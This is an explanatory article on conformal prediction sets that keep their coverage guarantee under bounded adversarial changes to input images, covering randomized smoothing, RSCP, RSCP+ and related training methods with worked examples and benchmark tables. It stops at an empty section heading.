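# Conformal prediction sets that withstand bounded adversarial input changes: randomized smoothing and its costs

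## Prediction sets, small input changes and averaging over noise

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of labels, called the prediction set, which contains the true label with a probability that the user chooses. It works with any classifier, but only if the inputs it meets in use are of the same kind as those used to calibrate it, and an adversary can break this condition by altering the inputs. For example, a classifier on a drone's small onboard computer may have to report how unsure it is about images that someone has altered. The usual defence runs the network hundreds or thousands of times per image, and each added run takes time and battery power.

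### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the version that suits neural networks, because it leaves the trained network unchanged and adds only a short calculation afterwards. It needs a score s(x, y) that measures how well the label y fits the input x, with a higher score for a better fit. The simplest choice is the probability that the network assigns to the label. Many authors use the opposite sign. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), for example, defines its classification score as minus the estimated probability, so a high score means a poor fit. Both conventions produce the same sets.

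The user keeps n labelled examples out of training. These form the calibration set. The network scores the true label of each one, and the user sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. For a target coverage of 1−α, the acceptance threshold q is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n+1) rounded down. When a new input arrives, the network scores every possible label in one forward pass (one run on one input), and the prediction set is

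C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≥ q }.

Take 19 calibration images of vehicles, with these scores for the true label:

0.12, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.69, 0.74, 0.78, 0.81, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99

For 90% coverage, α is 0.1, so k = 0.1 × 20 = 2 and q is the second-lowest score, 0.31. Suppose the network gives a new image truck 0.55, car 0.33, bus 0.08 and tractor 0.04. The prediction set is {truck, car}. A clearer image with truck at 0.92 gets {truck}. A lower threshold lets in more labels. At 0.31, no set can hold more than three, because the probabilities for one image add up to 1. If no label reaches 0.31, the set is empty, which is odd but allowed.

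The 90% comes from a counting argument. The new image's true-label score, still unknown, joins the 19 others to make 20 scores. If the 20 examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the two lowest places, so the set contains the true label with probability 18/20. This is exactly 90% if no scores tie, and the probability is at least 90% if some do.

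Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. The calibration examples must be kept out of training because a network tends to score its own training examples too well, and the new example's score would then no longer be exchangeable with theirs. The 90% coverage guarantee does not otherwise depend on the network's quality, so it holds even for a bad network.

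A bad network does not produce small prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) observes that returning every label would trivially achieve coverage. Split conformal prediction does this when there are too few calibration examples. With a 90% target and fewer than nine examples, k rounds down to zero, so no threshold exists and every label is included. The set then always contains the correct label but gives no information about which label it is. With enough data, the size of the sets depends on the network and the score, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in the procedure.

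The guarantee is also an average over test inputs and calibration sets, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. This is weaker than guaranteeing coverage for each particular input. If eight in nine images are taken by day and have 95% coverage, the rest, taken at night, can have 50% coverage and the average is still 90%. Coverage also depends on which examples are in the calibration set. For independent examples with continuous scores, the coverage from one fixed set of 19 scores varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration examples, the standard deviation is about 0.9 points. A deployed device uses one calibration set, so the coverage from that set matters more to its owner than the average over all possible sets.

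### The attacker

Now let somebody change the test image. The standard threat model, which Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, set out for this setting, allows the attacker to replace the clean input x with any x̃ in a ball of radius r around it:

‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ r.

The ℓ2 norm ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which here run from 0 to 1. The attacker knows the network's weights, the score and the threshold, and uses them to push the true label's score below q. In the vehicle example, lowering truck's score from 0.55 to 0.30 would be enough.

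After that the counting argument fails, because the 19 calibration scores come from untouched images and the twentieth comes from an image someone altered to score badly, so the 20 are no longer exchangeable. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which coverage fell from 90% to about 30%.

Robust coverage repairs the guarantee by requiring that, with probability at least 1−α over the calibration set and the clean test example, the prediction set contains the true label for every x̃ in the ball. The guarantee therefore holds regardless of which algorithm the attacker uses or how much the attacker knows, but it does not cover changes larger than r.

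Everything above concerns changes to the test input, which the literature calls evasion, and assumes that the calibration data are clean. A guarantee for a radius r around the test input does not protect against tampering with the calibration data, which moves the threshold and so affects every later prediction set. Suppose an insider replaces the two lowest-scoring images in the example, at 0.12 and 0.31, with two easy ones. The second-lowest score, which sets the threshold, rises from 0.31 to 0.44. True labels with scores between those values then drop out of the prediction sets, although no test image has changed and the user still believes that coverage is 90%.

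Restoring coverage under evasion requires a limit on how far the attacker can move a score. An ordinary neural network offers no useful limit, because a tiny change to the input can sharply lower its score for a label. In 2019, the exact worst case could be computed only for networks with up to about 100,000 activations (intermediate values), too few for a large image classifier. Randomized smoothing avoids this calculation by limiting changes in a score averaged over random noise instead of in the original score.

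### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input, runs the network, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the results. The noise is an independent Gaussian draw for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ. For any network, this average changes slowly as the image changes. Lecuyer and colleagues first derived a guarantee using the mathematics of differential privacy (a theory of how much one record can influence a published statistic), and Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

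An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Noise with σ = 0.5 therefore has an ℓ2 length of about 28, more than a hundred times that of an attack of radius 0.25.

The exact bound applies to any event that either happens or does not happen on each noisy copy, such as "the network's top label is truck" or "the score of truck is at least 0.31". Let p be the event's probability when the noise is centred on the clean image x. The bound gives how far this probability can fall when the attacker moves the centre by a vector δ of length r.

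Adding noise to x and to x + δ gives two clouds of noisy images. The event corresponds to a region of image space, and we know only that this region holds a fraction p of the first cloud. In the worst case it holds as little as possible of the second cloud, so it consists of the points where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the ratio of the second density to the first depends only on position along the direction of δ and increases in that direction. The worst region is therefore everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing.

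Only one dimension is left. Measured along δ from x, the first cloud is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The boundary has to leave a fraction p of it on the near side, so it sits at σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The second cloud has mean r, and the fraction of it on the near side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

If an event has probability p under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ centred at x, its probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) when the centre moves to x + δ, where δ has length r and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A shorter shift can lower the probability by less, so the bound still holds. The same argument with the sign reversed gives the upper bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

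If p = 0.9, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(p) = 1.282 and r/σ = 0.5, so the lower bound is Φ(1.282 − 0.5) = 0.783. An event that happens on 90% of noisy copies of the clean image therefore happens on between 78.3% and 96.3% of noisy copies of any attacked image within the radius. If the event is "the top label is truck", truck is guaranteed to remain the majority label until the lower bound reaches one half, at r = σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.64.

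The bound for votes also applies to the scores used in conformal prediction. Cohen and colleagues cite results by Levine and colleagues and by Salman and colleagues showing that, for any function with values between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹ of its average over the noise changes by at most r/σ over a distance r. If r is half of σ, a label whose score averages 0.9 over the noise on a clean image keeps an average of at least 0.783 throughout the ball.

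The bound assumes nothing about the network, and this generality can make it loose. Given only p, it cannot be improved, because a classifier with a flat boundary loses exactly this much. A real network may lose far less. Cohen and colleagues construct a toy classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same for every input, even though the radius certified by the formula can be made arbitrarily close to zero. For prediction sets, a loose bound adds unnecessary labels.

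### Why one image takes so many forward passes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, because it is the share of a Gaussian cloud in thousands of dimensions that falls in a region with no simple description. Instead, one estimates p by running the network on noisy copies of the image and counting how often the output falls in that region. If the true p is 0.9, the estimate has a standard error of 0.03 after 100 forward passes and 0.003 after 10,000. The estimate is too high about half the time, so a guarantee needs a margin for this error, called a sample correction. With a rough margin of three standard errors, an estimate of 0.9 from 100 passes supports only p ≥ 0.81, which lowers the bound in the example from 0.783 to about 0.65. With 10,000 passes, the bound is about 0.77.

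Establishing a high probability takes many passes, even when every noisy copy gets the same label. In that case, at 99.9% confidence, 100 passes certify the label out to a radius of 1.5σ, 10,000 passes to 3.2σ and 100,000 passes to 3.8σ, so using a thousand times as many passes increases the radius by a factor of only about 2.5.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 passes per image, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an image from ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, on a desktop graphics card. Finding only the smoothed classifier's top label, without a radius, can be done on ImageNet with 100 passes in 0.15 seconds, but the procedure then returns no label for 12% of images.

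Certification is slower on small boards. With the same 100,000 passes, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured 91.8 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia board for embedded AI, and 690.9 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, which ran a much more compact network. These times are for certifying a single label. A prediction set needs the same kind of work, since each pass on a noisy copy yields the scores of all labels at once. Every calibration image also needs its own noisy passes, but only once, before deployment.

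### What the noise does to accuracy

The bound holds for any network, but it is of little use when p is low, and p is very low for a network with ordinary training. Noise at these levels makes an image very different from any clean photograph, so a network trained only on clean photographs cannot be expected to classify the noisy copies correctly. Lin and colleagues compared standard smoothing at σ = 0.5 with and without noise in the training images. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier reached 63.4% accuracy with noise training and 8.4% without it, which is below the 10% of random guessing because a refusal to answer counts as an error. On ImageNet, the figures were 56.5% and 0.4%. Gendler and colleagues found the same problem in conformal prediction, where classifiers that handle Gaussian noise poorly often give large, uninformative prediction sets.

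Designers therefore train the network on noisy images, usually with the same σ they will use later. This restores p but not all of the accuracy, because strong noise removes detail that separates one class from another. In the 2019 experiments, accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1.0.

A denoiser can recover part of the loss. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and then classify the result. The diffusion model misestimates some of the noise, so they also fine-tune the classifier on the cases where these errors do the most harm. The smoothing bound still applies because the denoiser and classifier together are a function of the noisy image.

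The table gives accuracy on unattacked images and the lower bound for an event with p = 0.9 under an attack of radius 0.25.

| σ | Bound for p = 0.9, r = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.21 | 83% | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 77% | 67% | 76% | – |
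| 0.50 | 0.78 | 66% | 57% | 75% | 79% |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 47% | 44% | 60% | 68% |

The large ImageNet gain comes only partly from the denoiser, because Hedayatnia and colleagues also used a newer and larger classifier. They tested on only 100 ImageNet images, so the 79% has a standard error of about 4 points. On CIFAR-10, where both groups used a 110-layer residual network, the denoiser adds nothing at σ = 0.25 and 9 to 13 points at the higher noise levels. Every noisy copy of an ImageNet image has to go through both a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. This is inconvenient on a server, and it is hard to see how it would fit on a board that already needs a minute and a half per image with a small network.

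Increasing the noise σ has two opposing effects on prediction sets. It makes r/σ smaller, which shrinks the allowance for an attack. But it also makes the network less confident in the true label, so the calibration scores fall, the threshold falls with them, and more labels enter the set even without an attack. The bound column in the table doesn't show this second effect because it holds p at 0.9, whereas in practice p drops as σ grows.

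## The first guaranteed sets under attack, 2021–2022

Gendler and colleagues built the first prediction sets with guaranteed coverage under attack and presented them at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022. Other researchers had already extended conformal prediction to data that drift over time or whose mix of classes changes, but an attacker can cause shifts that are far harder to estimate. Hechtlinger and colleagues had come closest in 2018, with a score based on how typical an image is of a class. This score tended to hold up better under attack, but Ghosh, Shi and colleagues note in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (2023) that it had no theoretical guarantee.

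Gendler and colleagues wanted to compute prediction sets from the altered image alone, with robust coverage for any classifier, data distribution and number of calibration examples. They also wanted the sets to be as small as possible.

### What an attack does to ordinary sets

Their opening demonstration used VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges all the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the ball of radius r. With r = 0.125, this attack cut coverage from 90% to about 30%. Their method restored coverage to the target with slightly larger sets.

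The network still ranked the true label first on 55% of attacked images, down from 93% on clean ones, but its prediction sets contained the true label on only 30% of attacked images. Coverage can be lower than accuracy because a network this accurate gets a high threshold, which even the top-ranked label can miss. When that happens, every other label misses it too, and the set is empty. At least about a quarter of the attacked images therefore got an empty set. Users can tell from an empty set that something is wrong, which they can't do from a set of wrong labels.

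### Averaging the score and loosening the threshold

The method is called randomly smoothed conformal prediction, or RSCP. It starts from any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability the network gives to a label, and averages it over Gaussian noise v with standard deviation σ:

s̄(x, y) = E[ s(x + v, y) ].

It then puts the average on a different scale, using the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function:

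t(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( s̄(x, y) ).

An average of 0.5 becomes 0, an average of 0.9 becomes 1.28 and an average of 0.1 becomes −1.28. The new scale is useful because an attack can move some averages much further than others. When r is half of σ, an attack can lower an average of 0.50 by as much as 0.19, but an average of 0.05 by only 0.034. On the Φ⁻¹ scale both drops equal 0.5, so one allowance works for every image and label. The claim is that, for every x̃ within distance r of x,

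| t(x̃, y) − t(x, y) | ≤ r/σ.

The Neyman–Pearson argument proves this for events that either happen or do not happen on each noisy copy. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, extended it to scores while working on a different problem, the stability of maps that show which pixels influenced a network. One way to see the extension is to toss a biased coin for each noisy copy, with a probability of heads equal to that copy's score. Over the noise and the tosses together, the probability of heads is exactly s̄(x, y). "Heads" is an event, so the bound for events applies:

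Φ( Φ⁻¹(s̄(x, y)) − r/σ ) ≤ s̄(x̃, y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(s̄(x, y)) + r/σ ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to all three parts gives the claim.

Gendler and colleagues cite a different proof, by Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. It bounds the slope of t. Take σ = 1 and move the image a tiny step in a direction u. The average score then changes at the rate

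E[ s(x + v, y) (v · u) ],

where v · u is how far the noise reaches in the direction u. High scores on copies that lie ahead raise this rate, and high scores on copies that lie behind lower it. If the average is fixed at p, the rate is greatest when the score is 1 on every copy beyond a flat boundary and 0 on the rest. For Gaussian noise, this greatest rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the two factors cancel and t changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. With noise of standard deviation σ, the limit is 1/σ per unit, or r/σ over a distance r.

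Calibration works as before, with t in place of s, and gives a threshold q. For a new image x̃, which may or may not have been attacked, the prediction set is

C_r(x̃) = { y : t(x̃, y) ≥ q − r/σ }.

Gendler and colleagues define scores with the opposite sign, so they raise the threshold where this formula lowers it.

### Why the true label stays in the set

Let C(x) be the set that the unloosened threshold q would give for the clean image. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, write the proof of robust coverage as a chain of implications for the true label y:

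y ∈ C(x) ⇒ t(x, y) ≥ q ⇒ t(x̃, y) ≥ q − r/σ ⇒ y ∈ C_r(x̃).

The clean test image is exchangeable with the calibration images, and t treats them all the same way, so by the counting argument, y ∈ C(x) with probability at least 1−α. Whenever y ∈ C(x), the smoothing bound ensures that y ∈ C_r(x̃) for every x̃ in the ball at once, because that condition depends only on the clean image. Computing C_r(x̃) doesn't require the clean test image, which appears only in the proof.

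For a worked example, suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.30 on the averaged probability, and r/σ = 0.5. On the Φ⁻¹ scale the threshold is −0.524. Subtracting 0.5 gives −1.024, and converting back gives

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.30) − 0.5 ) ≈ 0.153.

The averaged probabilities also add up to 1, so a set can hold at most three labels at a threshold of 0.30 and at most six at 0.153.

Suppose the averaged probabilities for a clean image are truck 0.48, car 0.27, bus 0.17, van 0.05 and tractor 0.03. With the original threshold, the set is {truck}. An attack within the radius could lower truck to 0.29, which would remove it from the set. The loosened threshold keeps truck in the set under any such attack, but it also adds car and bus to the clean image's set.

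Applying the allowance on the Φ⁻¹ scale lowers the threshold less than subtracting a fixed amount from the plain average would. A fixed amount would have to cover the most sensitive averages, those near one half, so it would need to be almost 0.20. The threshold would then drop from 0.30 to about 0.10, which allows up to nine labels.

### Measured coverage and set size

In the main experiments, Gendler and colleagues used residual networks with 110 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 50 layers for ImageNet. They averaged over 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image, but only 64 of each ImageNet image because graphics memory was limited. They randomly split the held-out images into equal halves for calibration and testing, and repeated the split 50 times.

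They attacked the averaged scores with SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed classifiers. SmoothAdv follows the gradient of the network's average output over noisy copies of the input. Attacking the network's output on the clean input would be a weaker test, since RSCP never uses that output.

The table shows results for a 90% coverage target. The first two coverage rows come from Gendler and colleagues, and the RSCP rows come from a later rerun by Yan and colleagues with the same radii and noise levels. The rerun is not fully independent, because Romano and Weng worked on both papers. APS (adaptive prediction sets) is a score that also accounts for the total probability of the labels ranked above the one being scored.

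| Under attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius r | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Noise σ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Coverage, ordinary sets | 27.3% | 29.2% | 38.0% |
| Coverage, averaged score, threshold not loosened | 86.8% | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| Coverage, RSCP | 93.5% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| Average set size, RSCP | 2.1 of 10 | 14.3 of 100 | 16.6 of 1,000 |
| Coverage, RSCP with APS | 95.7% | 93.5% | 95.4% |
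| Average set size, RSCP with APS | 2.8 of 10 | 16.2 of 100 | 51.7 of 1,000 |

Averaging and training the network on noisy images account for most of the recovery, raising CIFAR-10 coverage from 27% to 87% with the threshold unchanged. Loosening the threshold adds almost seven points, although only about three were needed. The excess arises because the bound allows for the worst possible network as well as the worst possible attack. Part of it may also reflect a weak attack, and Gendler and colleagues say that a better algorithm might do more damage. The paper's second theorem concerns how low coverage can fall without the looser threshold, but its proof contains an error that was discovered later.

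The extra coverage requires larger sets. Yan and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 sets averaged 1.48 labels before loosening and 2.11 after. The sets grow even when nobody attacks, since the method cannot distinguish a clean image from an altered one. Gendler and colleagues suggest running an attack detector first and using RSCP only when it detects an attack. That would shrink the sets on clean images but give no protection against attacks the detector missed.

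Ghosh and colleagues also found that RSCP overshoots its target coverage, exceeding 95% under attack on all three datasets. They propose a weaker guarantee, in which the change to the image is random and the set must contain the true label with probability 1−α over that randomness as well. Their method needs no noisy copies at test time, and on randomly altered images it cut the average set by about 20 labels on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The weaker guarantee is reasonable for sensor noise but a poor substitute against an attacker, who does not choose changes at random.

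The APS score gives larger sets than the plain probability score, but its coverage is more even across classes. On CIFAR-10, Gendler and colleagues found that coverage with the plain probability score varied greatly by class and tended to fall short for birds, cats, deer and dogs. With APS, it was steady across all ten classes. RSCP guarantees only average coverage, so a user who cares about particular classes may prefer APS despite its larger sets.

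### Choosing the noise level

The guarantee holds for any σ, so users can choose the value that gives the smallest sets. A larger σ reduces the adjustment for attacks, but it also lowers the threshold before adjustment. If that threshold stayed at 0.30, as in the example, σ = r would lower it to 0.064 and allow up to 15 labels, while σ = 8r would lower it only to 0.26 and allow up to three.

Gendler and colleagues tried values of σ from half of r to eight times r on CIFAR-100, got the smallest sets at σ = 2r, and used that ratio in all their main experiments. It is a sensible default but not always the best choice. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.125, Yan and colleagues measured average set sizes of 2.00 labels at σ = 0.125, 2.11 at 0.25, 2.57 at 0.5 and 3.78 at 1.0. With each increase in σ, the loss of image detail enlarged the sets more than the smaller allowance shrank them.

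Protecting against larger attacks requires larger sets for the same reason. When Yan and colleagues kept σ at 2r and raised r from 0.125 to 0.25 and then 0.5, the average CIFAR-10 set grew from 2.1 to 3.3 and then 5.8 of the 10 labels. The allowance r/σ was 0.5 each time, so all the growth came from the noise.

### Networks that have never seen noise

All the RSCP results in the table use networks trained on noisy images. When Gendler and colleagues applied RSCP at σ = 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean images, coverage remained valid, but the sets contained nine of the ten labels on average.

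An uninformative score would also give sets of about nine labels out of ten. If noise leaves the network unable to tell the classes apart, the true label's averaged score looks like any other label's. A threshold low enough to admit 90% of the true labels then admits about 90% of the wrong ones too, so the sets average about nine labels even before any loosening. Choosing nine labels at random would meet the same coverage target.

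The effect is milder on larger problems. With standard training and the APS score, Ghosh and colleagues got RSCP sets that averaged 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet. They tested on random changes, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 16 and 52 in the table.

Gendler and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on SmoothAdv attacks as well as noise, with the same radius and σ as in the test. Without the looser threshold, its sets were smaller than those of the network trained on noise alone, but coverage fell just short of 90%, so the threshold still needed some allowance.

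### The running time and the missing margin

Gendler and colleagues timed their method on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a desktop graphics card. Each CIFAR-10 image took 4.9 seconds when they ran the 256 copies one after another and 0.031 seconds when they ran them as one batch, compared with 0.019 seconds for an ordinary prediction set. Batching helped this much because a single small image leaves most of the card idle. It saved much less on ImageNet, where 64 copies took 1.13 seconds in sequence and 0.44 seconds as a batch, compared with 0.098 seconds for an ordinary set. A small processor with little spare capacity or memory would presumably gain less from batching.

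Using more than 256 copies, or even more than 64, barely changed coverage or set size in these tests. This suggests the estimated averages were good enough against the attacks tried. However, the proof applies to the exact average s̄, which the algorithm can only estimate with the mean over a finite number of copies.

The difference matters most for labels close to the threshold. Suppose an attack brings truck's exact average down to 0.153, the loosened threshold in the example. Truck belongs in the set, but the mean over 256 copies can have a standard error of about 0.02, and that mean falls below the threshold about half the time. The calibration scores are also estimates, so the threshold is uncertain too. The counting argument still holds, because estimated scores are exchangeable when the user draws fresh noise in the same way for every image. However, the step from t(x, y) ≥ q to t(x̃,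 y) ≥ q − r/σ is no longer valid, because the smoothing bound limits only the change in the exact average, not the error in two separate estimates of it.

Gendler and colleagues acknowledged the approximation but left a bound on its error to future work. Without such a bound, the guarantee applies only to the exact version of RSCP, which cannot be run in practice. Yan and colleagues supplied the bound two years later.

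## Accounting for a limited number of noise samples, 2023–2024

RSCP's proof covers only the exact average score s̄(x, y), but the program uses an estimate ŝ(x, y), the mean score over N noisy copies of x. At ICLR 2024, Yan and colleagues added the missing bound on the estimation error and presented the first robust prediction sets whose guarantee applies to the program as it runs.

### Why not bound every calibration score?

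The obvious repair is to put an error margin around every estimate. Yan and colleagues explain why they avoided this. The threshold depends on the whole calibration set, so the proof would need all of its margins to hold at once. With 10,000 calibration images and a margin that holds with probability 0.999 for each, the probability that they all hold is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 4.5 in 100,000. A guarantee at that confidence is worthless.

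The calculation rules out 99.9% confidence per image, but one can still use the approach by fixing a total failure probability of 0.001 and giving each image a ten-thousandth of it. Each margin then has to hold with much higher confidence. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, this increases the margin only from 0.019 to 0.028 on a score that runs from 0 to 1.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) took this approach in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. They split the allowed failure probability equally between the calibration images and the labels of the test image, and calibrated for a higher coverage to compensate. It helped that their calibration sets had only 100 to 150 images, so each image got a larger share. Combined with RSCP's smoothing bound, their correction gave sets about the same size as those from Yan and colleagues' correction.

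### Treating the estimate as the score

RSCP+, the method of Yan and colleagues, uses the estimate ŝ itself as the score. The calibration scores then need no margin for estimation error, because the program computes ŝ exactly. The counting argument still holds when each image gets fresh noise. Only the test image still needs a margin, because the proof must relate the estimate on the clean image to the estimate on the attacked image, and the smoothing bound relates only the exact averages.

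Hoeffding's inequality supplies the two missing links. For N independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their mean misses the exact average by more than b in a given direction is at most e^(−2Nb²). Setting this equal to a small β gives the margin

b = √( ln(1/β) / 2N ).

For the true label y, the proof then has four steps:

1. ŝ(x, y) ≥ q, by calibration
2. s̄(x, y) ≥ ŝ(x, y) − b, by Hoeffding
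3. s̄(x̃, y) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(s̄(x, y)) − r/σ ), by the smoothing bound
4. ŝ(x̃, y) ≥ s̄(x̃, y) − b, by Hoeffding

Steps 2 and 4 each fail with probability at most β. To make up for this, the user calibrates for coverage of 1−α+2β instead of 1−α. Chaining the steps together gives the prediction set

C⁺(x̃) = { y : ŝ(x̃, y) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(q − b) − r/σ ) − b }.

If q is no larger than b, the set contains every label. Yan and colleagues use scores with the opposite sign, so they add the margins to the threshold where this formula subtracts them.

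They used β = 0.001, which barely changes the calibration. With 4,750 calibration images and a 90% target, q becomes the 465th lowest score instead of the 475th. The margin b has a much larger effect. The table continues the earlier example, with a calibration threshold of 0.30 on the averaged probability and r/σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies N | Margin b | Final threshold | Most labels a set can hold |
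|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.116 | below 0 | all |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 17 |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.104 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 8 |
| exact average | 0 | 0.153 | 6 |

With 256 noisy copies, the first margin lowers the threshold from 0.30 to 0.184, the allowance for the attack lowers it to 0.081, and the second margin lowers it below zero. Since no probability is negative, the prediction set then includes every label. The threshold first rises above zero at about 400 copies. It rises slowly after that, because halving the margin takes four times as many forward passes.

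Step 4 also requires the noise to be independent of the attacked image. An attacker who knew the 256 noise draws in advance could look for an image that scores badly on those particular copies while its exact average stays high, and the margin doesn't cover that. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states this condition for smoothing in general. The attacker may know the network, but the defender draws fresh noise for every query, after the attacker has chosen the image. A device that reused one stored batch of noise to save computation would therefore lose the guarantee if the batch leaked.

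### All the labels, on all three datasets

Yan and colleagues ran RSCP+ at the same radii as before, using 256 copies and σ = 2r. On the datasets with 10, 100 and 1,000 labels, its prediction sets contained every label, so they satisfied the guarantee but ruled out no labels.

With these settings, the formula turns any calibration threshold below about 0.36 into a final threshold below zero, so every image gets every label. Since the failure was total, the calibration thresholds on all three datasets must have been below 0.36. A larger β would hardly have helped, because at β = 0.01 the margin is still 0.095 and the user has to calibrate for 92% coverage, which lowers q.

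There are two ways out: more noisy copies, or a different score. Yan and colleagues concentrated on the score.

### Reshaping the score before averaging

Robust sets are too large because lowering the threshold admits extra labels. For true labels, the extra coverage is the share of scores between the old and new thresholds, which is roughly the density of scores near the threshold times the size of the drop. If fewer scores lay near the threshold, the same drop would admit fewer labels.

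The smoothing bound holds for the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, so the score can be reshaped before averaging. Stretching the averaged scores directly would break the bound. Post-training transformation (PTT) reshapes the score in two steps, without retraining the network. It needs another 500 labelled images, separate from the calibration set, and the network's scores for their true labels.

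The first step replaces a score by its rank u, the share of those 500 scores that lie below it. The second applies a steep S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. For a 90% target and scores where higher is better, the new score is

1 / ( 1 + e^(−400(u − 0.1)) ).

A score equal to the 50th lowest of the 500 becomes 0.5, one five places lower becomes 0.02, and one five places higher becomes 0.98. PTT thus turns each noisy copy's score into a nearly binary indicator of whether the label scores above the tenth percentile.

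PTT never reverses the order of two scores, so it would leave ordinary prediction sets unchanged, but it matters here because the scores are averaged afterwards. In the uncorrected version of RSCP on CIFAR-10, lowering the threshold added 0.63 labels to the average set without PTT and 0.31 with it. The average set before lowering stayed at about 1.5 labels. PTT also tends to move the calibration threshold towards 0.5, where there is more room to subtract two margins.

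Yan and colleagues have no proof that PTT always helps. They analysed a toy problem with two classes on a line, where the network's probability rises steadily from one class to the other. In this problem, a hard cut-off gives the lowest density at the threshold of any increasing score with the same threshold. With σ and r both 0.01, the cut-off reduced the average set size from 1.62 labels to 0.92.

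They then built a case in which PTT does harm. Outside the range of the real data, the network very slightly favours the wrong class. Before the transformation, this barely changes the average score. PTT turns the slight preference into a full vote for the wrong class, and strong noise pushes many copies outside the data's range. At σ = 0.3 the average set grew from 0.525 to 0.529 labels, whereas at σ = 0.1 and 0.2 it shrank. The harm is tiny, and the case needs a specially designed score and a 50% coverage target. The mechanism is still plausible, because networks do behave oddly on inputs unlike their training data.

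### Training for small robust sets

The second remedy, robust conformal training (RCT), changes the network. It builds on a 2021 method by Stutz and colleagues that imitates conformal prediction during training. The method splits each training batch in two, computes a threshold from one part, and uses it to form prediction sets for the other. Sorting scores and deciding whether a label belongs in a set are abrupt operations that give no useful gradient, so the method replaces both with smooth approximations. It then adds one penalty when the set omits the true label and another when the set holds more than one label.

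RCT adds the noise and the allowance r/σ to this imitation, so the network learns to keep sets small after the threshold drops. Yan and colleagues used eight noisy copies per training image and retrained only the last layer. On CIFAR-10 this took 95 minutes on two Nvidia V100 graphics cards, compared with 50 minutes for the 2021 method.

RCT's addition to the 2021 training method is essential. Yan and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 using uncorrected RSCP. Sets averaged 2.11 labels with the original network, 3.50 after training with the 2021 method, and 1.93 after training with RCT. A network tuned for small sets on clean images apparently works poorly once noise and an allowance for adversarial changes are added.

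RCT adds no overhead at test time. PTT adds about 10% to the time needed to compute scores, and this overhead does not grow with network size.

### A tighter margin for the test image

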